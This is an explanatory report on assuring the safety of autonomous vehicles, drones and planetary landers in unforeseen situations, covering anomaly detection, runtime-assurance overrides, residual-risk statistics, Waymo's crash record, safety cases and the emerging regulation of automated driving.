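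One version of the fast check, which compared whole images from simulated drives, wrongly flagged 5 percent of ordinary scenes. That rose to 57 percent when its stored examples came only from other routes, because it treated new streets as anomalies.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that does the slow computation before an alarm. During normal flight, one model marks possible landing places (about 6 seconds) and another lists dangers to avoid, such as people or high temperatures (4 to 16 seconds). After an alarm, the drone needs about a hundredth of a second to check a landing place against the list and 1.3 seconds to plan a path. That delay is acceptable for a drone that can hover, but a car at 30 mph would travel about 17 metres in 1.3 seconds.

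On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version classified 90 percent of scenes correctly, giving equal weight to safe and dangerous ones. It correctly classified a ladder as safe to approach and a ladder with a person on it as unsafe. OpenAI's o3-mini, which classified each scene on the spot, scored 87 percent. The result depended heavily on which small language model compared the descriptions. Versions using two other small models scored 73 and 66 percent, and the model that did best here did worst of the three in a test about boats. A developer therefore cannot know in advance which model will suit an unforeseen situation.

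### Driving models that reason in words

Some newer driving models produce a written explanation along with the path they plan to follow. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model from the chip company NVIDIA whose explanations link each manoeuvre to its causes. For example, the model might output that the car should slow down because a worker is stepping into the lane.

On difficult cases, the model's planned paths were up to 12 percent more accurate than those of a similar model that produced only a path. In NVIDIA's tests in a closed-loop simulator, where the car's own actions affect what happens next, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. It also drove a real car successfully in a city, taking 99 milliseconds to respond. A car at 30 mph travels just over a metre in that time.

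These simulator results are relative, so a 35 percent reduction could mean that the car left the road in 13 percent of runs instead of 20 percent, or in 1.3 percent instead of 2 percent. The results suggest that reasoning helps in difficult cases, but not that it makes those cases safe.

The written reasons can help engineers find mistakes only if the car acts on them. Further training made the model's actions 37 percent more consistent with its reasons. It also improved the quality of the reasoning by 45 percent, although another AI model graded it.

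NVIDIA says a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, is available for commercial use. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes a public contest the company has set up, which measures how long a model can drive through simulated copies of real scenes without causing an incident. This measure is easier to interpret than a percentage improvement, but it depends on which scenes the organisers choose.

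### Overriding a system that changes itself

A machine that can replan may do things in operation that it never did in a test. Remote Agent could have needed to make a new plan at any second of its two-day run, so there were 172,800 possible starting times. Its engineers could not test them all, so they identified 25 moments when the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests at and around them. The tests revealed two new bugs. The engineers estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5 percent of the starting times, and they prepared a procedure for that case.

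Learning causes a deeper problem because it changes the system after testing. Suppose a delivery robot completes 10,000 test runs without an accident and then teaches itself a new way to cross kerbs. Those runs are evidence about the old version, and nobody has tested the new one. Learning a new task can also damage a neural network's old skills by altering connections they depend on, a problem Liu and colleagues discuss as catastrophic forgetting. Testers would therefore have to repeat the old tests as well as add new ones.

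A company can do this and get any legally required approval before it updates a fleet, but a robot that learns in the middle of a task cannot. The managers of Deep Space 1 would not accept even a small fix that their own engineers had written and tested overnight.

Engineers usually let the adaptive software control the machine only while a much simpler controller could still take over and keep it safe. This approach is called runtime assurance, and the Simplex architecture is a well-known form of it. Engineers then have to verify only the simple controller and the rule for switching to it. Deep Space 1 had a basic version of this protection. Havelund and colleagues explain that a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could turn off Remote Agent.

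For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller might just brake. It has to take over when the distance to the obstacle falls to

d = vτ + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 metres a second), with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, d is about 16 metres. If those figures are right and the car detects the obstacle, it will stop in time whatever the adaptive software has learned.

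Now suppose a truck has spilled diesel on the road, so the car can slow by only 2 metres per second squared and would need 46 metres to stop. The simple controller still takes over at 16 metres, as designed, and the car hits the obstacle at about 24 mph. The controller was verified, but the proof assumed more grip than the road now provides.

Ganai and colleagues point out that methods for proving such controllers safe need a precise model of the surroundings and a definition of what counts as failure. A drone's backup controller might be guaranteed to land on a flat roof, but it would land there even if the roof were on fire. Maguire and colleagues argue that a novelty can invalidate any safe region that designers defined beforehand. Wrong measurements can also defeat the override. Schiaparelli's estimated altitude was below ground level, so a backup controller that used the same estimate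 would have shut off the thrusters too.

Designers can give the override its own sensors to make it harder to defeat. Volvo's emergency braking system, which was separate from Uber's software, might have prevented the Tempe crash if it had been on.

They can also choose more cautious assumptions. If the car always assumed a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it would stop in time on the diesel. But on a dry road it would start braking 46 metres from every stationary obstacle in its path, including the last car in a queue at a red light. A better design might measure grip while driving and adjust when it starts braking, although the car may already be braking when it reaches the slippery patch.

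## Estimating the risk from events not yet seen

A backup controller designed for dry roads is safe only if diesel spills are rare, so someone has to estimate how often such design assumptions fail. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. Part of it comes from events that a fleet has never encountered, and the main evidence about those events is the distance the fleet has driven without them.

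### The rule of three

If a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

This is the rule of three. Equivalently, if a car has no events in n miles, the 95 percent upper bound on its event rate is about 3/n per mile. A car with a higher rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of driving n miles without an event. This does not mean that the car is 95 percent likely to be safe.

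*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to US roads, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Injuries are much more common, so showing the same for the injury rate would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

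Real fleets will have some deaths, which increases the distance needed to test their safety. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles for there to be an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The figure of 275 million miles comes from an exact formula, so the objection does not affect it, but it matters for very safe cars. For a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, one of the bell-curve formulas gives only 78 million miles. By the rule of three, even no deaths over that distance would leave an upper bound of 3.8 deaths per 100 million miles, more than three times the human rate.

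### When the software or the city changes

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same, but companies keep updating their cars and moving into new cities. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. Under a strict reading, the count of test miles goes back to zero at every release.

Bayesian inference can carry over some earlier evidence. It starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as the fleet drives more miles. When a fleet has had no failures, though, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and few people can justify a complete set of them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only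 what they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the car already meets its engineering goal. Of all the sets of starting probabilities that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Let θ be the assessor's starting confidence, ε the goal and p the rate to rule out. With no deaths in n miles, the worst case is that the car either just meets the goal or is just worse than p. The confidence that its rate is no higher than p is then

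θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95 percent gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues take p as the human death rate and ε as a hundredth of it. They give the results for 10 and 90 percent, and the other two rows follow from the formula:

| Starting confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
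| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows that an assessor who is confident enough beforehand needs no road evidence at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, and on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be sound. Even so, 90 percent confidence that a new car will kill a hundredth as many people is a lot to assume.

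An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident in a car's safety needs about 186 million miles without a death to support a claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. If there has been one death, the assessor needs 3.9 billion miles. The requirement grows this much because the least favourable reading of the assessor's initial belief is that the car is close to perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence against that belief.

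For a new version or city, the assessor also states how confident they are that it is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the fleet has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the original claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99 percent confidence it needs about 19 million more, and at 80 percent about 170 million, which is more than the original claim needed.

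The method also depends on what the company recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either lets the car proceed or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that a log that counts failures without separating the two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. It can also be hard to tell whether an intervention was needed. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise.

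### The heavy tail

Developers usually improve a car by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and driving on. How well this works depends on how many different things can go wrong. Imagine two fleets that each meet one dangerous surprise every 10,000 miles:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
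| All surprises together | One per 10,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| After engineers fix 100 kinds | None left | 0.1% fewer |

In 10 million miles, each fleet encounters about 1,000 surprises, and the two have the same safety record before any repairs. Fleet A will almost certainly have encountered all 100 kinds, most of them about ten times. In fleet B, nearly every surprise will have been of a different kind, and fixing them all would remove only about 1 percent of its risk.

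Koopman (2018) made this argument in a talk to a NASA workshop, using even rarer surprises. In the harder of his two examples, engineers fix everything they find in a billion miles of testing, but the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. A distribution has a heavy tail when many rare kinds of surprise add up to a large share of the total.

The example does not show which fleet real cars resemble, so Koopman was right to put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. The example also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) suggests generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations. Uber's later change, which kept an object's track when its label changed, should help with many objects nobody has listed. In *Edge Cases and the Long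 Tail of Safety*, Koopman suggests remote assistance for many of the remaining surprises.

### Counting the surprises that occurred once

A company can use its own log to estimate how much of the tail it has yet to see. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only two counts:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N.

N is the number of surprises in the log, and N₁ is the number whose kind appears exactly once. If N is 1,000 and N₁ is 120, about 12 percent of the next surprises should be of a kind the company has never recorded. At one surprise per 10,000 miles, a new kind should appear about every 83,000 miles.

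This works because 120 of the 1,000 logged surprises are of a kind that appears nowhere among the other 999. Each of those 120 would have been new to a company that had logged only the others. The next real surprise will be compared with 1,000 logged surprises instead of 999, so the chance that it will be new should be about the same, or 12%.

The estimate differs greatly between the two fleets. After 10 million miles, almost no kind of surprise would appear only once in fleet A's log, so the estimate would be close to zero. In fleet B's log, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only ones of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99 percent.

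It rests on several assumptions:

- **The surprises are independent.** In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops, largely for the same reason. Adding those to the log above would lower the estimate from 12 to under 5 percent, although the company would have learned about only one event. Analysts should count such a cluster once.
- **Conditions stay the same.** A log from Phoenix says little about new kinds of surprise in a snowy city, or after an update that introduces new mistakes.
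- **Engineers define the kinds consistently.** If they file a sofa and a wardrobe under "furniture", the estimate goes down. If they give every object its own entry, it goes up. They should fix the categories before they count.
- **The log is complete.** A surprise that neither the car nor anyone else noticed is missing from both counts.

The estimate also covers how often new kinds of events will occur, not how much harm they will do, so a new kind of litter counts the same as a new kind of flood. A company could make a separate estimate for surprises that led to hard braking or contact, but it would have far fewer events to count.

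### Waymo's crash record

Crash statistics avoid the problem of sorting surprises into kinds, because they include every reported crash whatever caused it. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
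|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the Waymo crash counts implied by the published reductions, about 3, 80 and 183. They cover chance variation in those counts but not errors in the benchmark.

The benchmark comes from police reports and excludes freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. For the injury comparison, it also assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day.

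*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It uses the crash reports that companies filed with the US regulator, and counts crashes after which, in the researchers' judgment, a reasonable person would have called the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

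The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on very few crashes.

The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 across the wider urban area. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the weight Waymo gives to dense districts, which is reasonable if its cars do most of their driving there. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in the company's own figures and 76 percent fewer in the other study.

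Two other objections can be partly answered. About half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so they had fewer people to injure, but airbags also deploy in empty cars, and the airbag rate fell just as far. The human benchmark also includes old cars without modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that included a comparison with recent models. Compared with those models, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

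Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over that distance. The rule of three puts the upper bound on Waymo's rate at 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 2.2. This human rate is higher than the one Kalra and Paddock used because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and covers only city streets. Waymo also considers its mileage too low to compare deaths separately.

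Nobody can make such comparisons for the other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but it compares only the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen.

### What a good average leaves out

A low crash rate is also evidence about unforeseen events, because any crashes they caused in Waymo's 271 million miles are included in the total. If many small surprises were together causing a lot of injuries under those conditions, the rate would be higher. But the rate is much weaker evidence about a new fault, or about one that affects the whole fleet on a single day.

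Waymo's figures combine all its software releases. An earlier update from Waymo (2026) gave a total of about 220 million miles in March 2026. By June the total was 271 million, an increase of roughly 4 million miles a week. If the whole fleet switched to a new release, it would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that the release was safer than human drivers, which would take three to four weeks. Showing that the release was no worse than Waymo's past record would take about 271 million such miles, or more than a year, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. Minor crashes give an earlier warning, but only of faults that cause both minor and serious crashes.

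Faults shared by a whole fleet are even harder to detect from an average. A flaw might kill 20 people on one day every ten years, perhaps in an earthquake. If the fleet drove 200 million miles a year, it would cover 2 billion miles in those ten years, so the flaw alone would cause one death per 100 million miles, about the same rate as human drivers. Yet in nine years out of ten, the statistics would include no deaths from it.

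Koopman points out in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that human drivers make many of their mistakes independently, while robotaxis run the same software. If 98 percent of cars can handle a dead traffic signal, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 that cannot when all the signals fail at once.

Crash statistics also leave out harm without a collision, such as the ambulance delay in San Francisco, and dangerous acts that happened to hurt nobody, such as passing the school bus in Austin.

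An average also may not show who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen argue that being safer than human drivers overall is only one of several conditions for acceptable safety. They say a car should also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in a way that would be negligent for a human driver. A fleet that halved deaths among passengers but doubled them among cyclists might cause fewer deaths overall and still fail the condition on shifting risk. Waymo reports 86 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists than the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues had only three cyclist crashes in their data, and their interval runs from 62 percent fewer than human drivers to more than three times as many.

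Teoh and colleagues also caution that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a fleet "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer "on a limited scale".

### Missions that fly once

A planetary lander has no fleet record. If a design succeeds on its only flight, the exact form of the rule of three excludes only success rates below 5 percent. Showing a success rate of at least 99 percent would take 299 successful landings in a row.

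Ground tests provide less evidence of reliability than they seem to. Before Deep Space 1's Remote Agent software flew, engineers ran it for more than 300 hours without encountering the deadlock that later stopped it in space. That record gives an upper bound of about one deadlock per 100 hours. At that rate, a two-day run would have a 38 percent chance of a deadlock. The ground tests also differed from the flight, so this bound may have been too low.

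Mission engineers therefore test the parts many times and calculate the risk of the whole. If a landing has five steps and each works 99 percent of the time, all five work about 95 percent of the time. This assumes that the steps fail independently, but a wrong altitude estimate can make the parachute release, engine burn and touchdown all fail.

A simulation of the whole descent includes such links. After 3,000 simulated landings without a crash, the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than 1 in 1,000, but only for failures that the simulator can produce. Schiaparelli's parachute model, for example, left out a likely cause of the fast swinging.

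A risk model can't be used to calculate the risk from events it leaves out. Engineers can estimate that risk from how often earlier missions failed for reasons missing from their own analyses. Zhao and colleagues want this kind of evidence behind a starting belief. But the estimate is rough, because there have been few landings and each design is different. Engineers compensate with wider margins, outside reviewers and tests of combined failures.

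The managers then decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. For a robotic mission, they can accept a chance of failure that no regulator would allow for a bus, because a failure usually means losing money and scientific results without loss of life. NASA accepted such a risk for Deep Space 1 after its star tracker failed.

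## Writing the safety case

NASA's managers could decide for themselves whether to risk Deep Space 1, but a company that wants to run robotaxis has to convince regulators and the public that people on the street will be safe enough. The company makes this argument in a safety case.

HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a British proposal for approving automated vehicles, says a safety case should contain evidence about the vehicle, the safety analysis, the tests and the company's safety management. The case should also contain a safety argument, which explains why all this evidence together is enough. Without that argument, an assessor could read every test report and still not know whether the tests covered the right things.

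### A small case for unforeseen situations

Suppose the company behind the imaginary city robotaxi, with its 35 mph limit, claims that the car is acceptably safe when it meets situations nobody foresaw. That claim is too broad to test, so the company splits it into seven smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The company has stated the car's limits | A written ODD, with tests on both sides of each limit | The ODD omits something that matters, such as how local drivers treat dark signals |
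| It has searched adequately for hazards | Hazard analysis, road logs and simulated scenarios | Every search missed the same kind of event |
| The car notices novelty | Detection rates for objects kept out of training | Real hazards differ from the test objects |
| The car responds safely | Track tests and simulations of each fallback | The software misreads the scene and picks the wrong fallback |
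| Help is available | Response times, and a drill in which hundreds of cars ask at once | A real emergency lasts longer or affects more cars than the drill |
| The residual risk is acceptable | A risk estimate and the fleet's crash record | The estimate depends on events nobody has counted |
| Someone is watching the assumptions | A list of assumptions, each with a monitor and a person responsible | Nobody wrote down the assumption that fails |

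The company then divides each claim again until it reaches statements that a test can support. The claim about noticing novelty might branch like this:

- **Claim:** The car notices unfamiliar hazards in time to stop.
  - **The detector flags at least 90 percent of them from 50 metres away.** Evidence: a track test with 300 objects that its developers had never seen.
  - **The brakes act within 0.2 seconds of an alarm.** Evidence: worst-case timing measurements.
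  - **Assumption:** The 300 objects resemble the hazards on real streets.

The 50-metre figure depends on other parts of the case. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds needs about 44 metres to stop. If the company raised the limit to 45 mph, the car would need about 71 metres, and this branch would no longer support the claim even though the detector had not changed. Writing the case as a tree makes such dependencies easier to find.

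Small doubts also add up, like the risks of the separate steps in a landing. An assessor who is 95 percent sure of each of the seven claims can be only about 70 percent sure of all seven if the doubts are independent. In practice, the doubts are often linked. For example, if the company never thought of floodwater, it probably left floodwater out of both the detector tests and the fallback tests.

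### A formula for the remaining risk

To estimate the residual risk, let λ be the number of novel hazards per mile and m the share of them that the car misses. Let h_m be the chance that a missed hazard leads to harm, and h_d the chance that a detected one does. The expected number of harmful events per mile is

R = λ × [m × h_m + (1 − m) × h_d].

In this invented example, the car meets one novel hazard every 100,000 miles, or 1,000 in 100 million miles. It misses 10 percent of them. Harm follows in 5 percent of the misses and 0.1 percent of the detected cases:

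missed hazards: 1,000 × 10% × 5% = 5.0

detected hazards: 1,000 × 90% × 0.1% = 0.9

The total is 5.9 harmful events per 100 million miles. If engineers halve the misses, it falls to 2.5 + 0.95 = 3.45. Even a detector that missed nothing would leave one harmful event per 100 million miles, and only better responses could reduce that.

Whether 5.9 is acceptable depends on what counts as harm. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers had 377 crashes with a reported injury per 100 million miles, so 5.9 more would hardly change the total. But they had only 21 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and 5.9 is more than a quarter of that. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) explains that residual risk has to be acceptable by "valid societal or moral concepts", which engineers cannot settle by measurement.

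None of the four inputs is easy to measure:

| Input | Value in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Novel hazards per mile | 1 in 100,000 | Logs omit hazards that neither the car nor anyone else noticed |
| Share missed | 10% | Testers can stage only hazards they have thought of |
| Harm after a miss | 5% | Most misses end harmlessly, and nobody records them |
| Harm after detection | 0.1% | Such harm is so rare that engineers have to rely on simulation |

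Suppose the fleet drives 10 million miles and meets 100 novel hazards, and engineers later find all of them in the recordings, including ten that the cars missed. The 95 percent interval for the miss rate runs from about 5 to 18 percent. If harm follows 5 percent of missed hazards and 0.1 percent of detected ones, the expected total is between 3.4 and 9.6 harmful events per 100 million miles. But even if none of the ten misses caused harm, the chance of harm after a miss could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With that chance and a miss rate of 10 percent, the total would be about 27 per 100 million miles.

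The formula also leaves out harm from false alarms. If f is the number of false alarms per mile and h_f the chance that one causes harm, such as a rear-end collision, the full version is

R = λ × [m × h_m + (1 − m) × h_d] + f × h_f.

With one false alarm every 1,000 miles, the car has 100,000 false alarms in 100 million miles. If one in 50,000 causes harm, they add two harmful events, for a total of 7.9. Suppose engineers lower the detector's threshold, which halves the misses but doubles the false alarms. The change prevents 2.45 harmful events and causes two more, a net reduction of only 0.45. If one false alarm in 20,000 caused harm, the same change would cause five more harmful events and make the car more dangerous.

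A company can count false alarms much more easily than misses, so it may give false alarms too much weight. Uber had a record of 25 rear-end collisions when it chose to delay emergency braking, but it had no comparable count of the people its software might fail to recognise.

### What the standards ask about unknowns

Several standards and methods help companies write a safety case. UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as non-prescriptive, meaning that companies must provide evidence but can choose their methods. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems. The University of York has published AMLAS, a method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, and SACE, which does the same for a whole autonomous system in a complex environment.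 Waymo and the truck company Aurora have published their own frameworks.

| Document | What it covers | What it asks about unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The whole safety case | Argue that the remaining unknowns are acceptable, and keep looking for them in service |
| ISO 21448 | Harm when nothing has broken | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from the rest is low enough |
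| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, testing and monitoring of the driving system | Combine evidence from all three stages |
| AMLAS | One learned component | Show that the data suit the intended conditions, and plan for inputs that break the assumptions |
| SACE | The whole system and its surroundings | Show that the system stays safe if it leaves its intended conditions |
| Waymo's framework | Waymo's driving system and service | Look for hazards in the equipment, the driving behaviour and daily operations |
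| Aurora's framework | Aurora's vehicles and the company itself | Cover ordinary driving, faults, misuse and unavoidable events, and correct problems found later |

ISO 21448 addresses unknown scenarios most directly. It has the developer choose an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm, and turn it into a validation target, such as a number of test miles. SACE is more useful for a car that has already left its ODD, because it has a separate stage for that situation. AMLAS would help with the robotaxi's novelty detector but not with its queue for remote assistance.

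*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends using UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 together. However, ISO/TS 5083 exempts driving systems that were already in operation or development when it was published, according to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems*.

All of these documents leave the developer to decide how much risk from unknowns is too much, so two companies could follow the same standard and set very different limits. Outsiders cannot easily compare these limits, because Waymo and Aurora have published the structure of their safety cases but not all the evidence.

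### How space agencies make the argument

Space agencies usually spread the same material over several documents. In a hazard report, engineers name one hazard, such as a leaking fuel tank, list its causes, and describe a control for each cause and a test of that control. A safety panel reviews the report and can refuse to approve it. For hazards that could kill people, NASA and the European space standards (ECSS) generally require that no combination of two failures, two operator errors, or one of each can cause a death.

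For an uncrewed lander, these reports mainly cover risks to the people who fuel and launch it. Engineers use fault analysis to study the risk to the mission itself. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they ask what happens if each part fails. In a fault tree, they start from a disaster and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it, such as two altimeters failing on the same landing.

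A list of failed parts would not have revealed Hakuto-R's problem, because its altimeter was working when the software rejected the readings. The agencies therefore add independent reviews. NASA has outside boards examine a project at set stages, and a separate centre in West Virginia checks the software of its most important missions. But reviewers can judge only the design they are given, and ispace changed the landing site after its critical design review.

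Engineers also try to "test as you fly", which means testing the real equipment in the configuration it will have on the mission. In a test of the Mars Polar Lander's leg deployment, engineers wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so the false touchdown signal did not appear. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test, according to JPL's review of the lander's loss.

Even thorough analysis can greatly underestimate the risk of a new design. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. In 2011, after 30 years of flights, NASA analysts estimated that the risk on the first flight had been about 1 in 12. NASA's *System Safety Handbook* now recommends adding a margin for risks that analysts do not know about or have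 underestimated. Car companies could add a similar margin to the formula above, although nobody knows how large it should be.

### Approval before deployment

A robotaxi company may have to show its safety case to an authority before it can carry passengers, depending on where it operates:

| Place | What the company must show | Who checks first | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
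| Countries applying UN Regulation 185 | A safety case and a safety management system | A national approval authority | Period for objections still open |
| European Union | That the system poses no unreasonable risk | A national approval authority | In force |
| Britain | Safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers | The government | Act passed, full scheme planned for 2027 |
| United States, federal | That the vehicle meets existing safety standards | The manufacturer | Performance rules in preparation |
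| California | Test miles and a safety case | The state's DMV | New rules approved in April |
| China | Compliance with a national standard for automated driving | The government | Published, applies from July 2027 |

The UN rules from June 2026 consist of two texts. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation, GTR 26, also suits countries that let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor may review it under GTR 26.

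A UN official expects Regulation 185 to take effect in January 2027, when the period for objections ends, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's passages on testing. The manufacturer must explain how its scenarios provide "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the metrics and targets it used. Assessors consider the results from simulation, test tracks and real roads together. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven do not count as evidence, but this goes further than the quoted passages, which include real-world testing. The passages also concern foreseeable conditions, so a manufacturer could reach every coverage target without reducing its unknown hazards.

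Officials are still working out how to apply the new rules. A British paper identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has asked for a discussion of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Engineers may be unable to explain or reproduce such a model's decisions, so it would be hard to write a safety case that covers the system part by part. A new workshop on these questions first met on 15 October.

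The European Union already requires manufacturers to submit documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk, in addition to passing the prescribed tests. The 2022 text of its regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible limit. At an average speed of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. In the worked example, novel hazards cause 5.9 harmful events over the same distance. If about one in 15 of those events were fatal, novel hazards alone would reach the limit.

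Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, a self-driving car that meets existing vehicle standards needs no federal approval. A company needs an exemption if its car does not meet them, for example because it has no steering wheel. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a more flexible process, in which the agency first permits a limited service and changes the conditions as the technology develops. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026. It also plans new voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until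 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United States voted for the UN texts, but that vote does not change US law.

A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require safety cases for self-driving cars. A House panel advanced it on 10 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* points out that federal vehicle standards must use objective terms, but two competent assessors can disagree about whether a safety case's argument is convincing.

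A separate transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers of heavy automated vehicles to prepare a safety case and certify their own compliance, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. It would not cover most robotaxis. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) called the bill's section on automated vehicles significant bipartisan progress. In mid-November, petitioners were still urging Democrats to abandon the new transport bill, according to Wilson's (2026) *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

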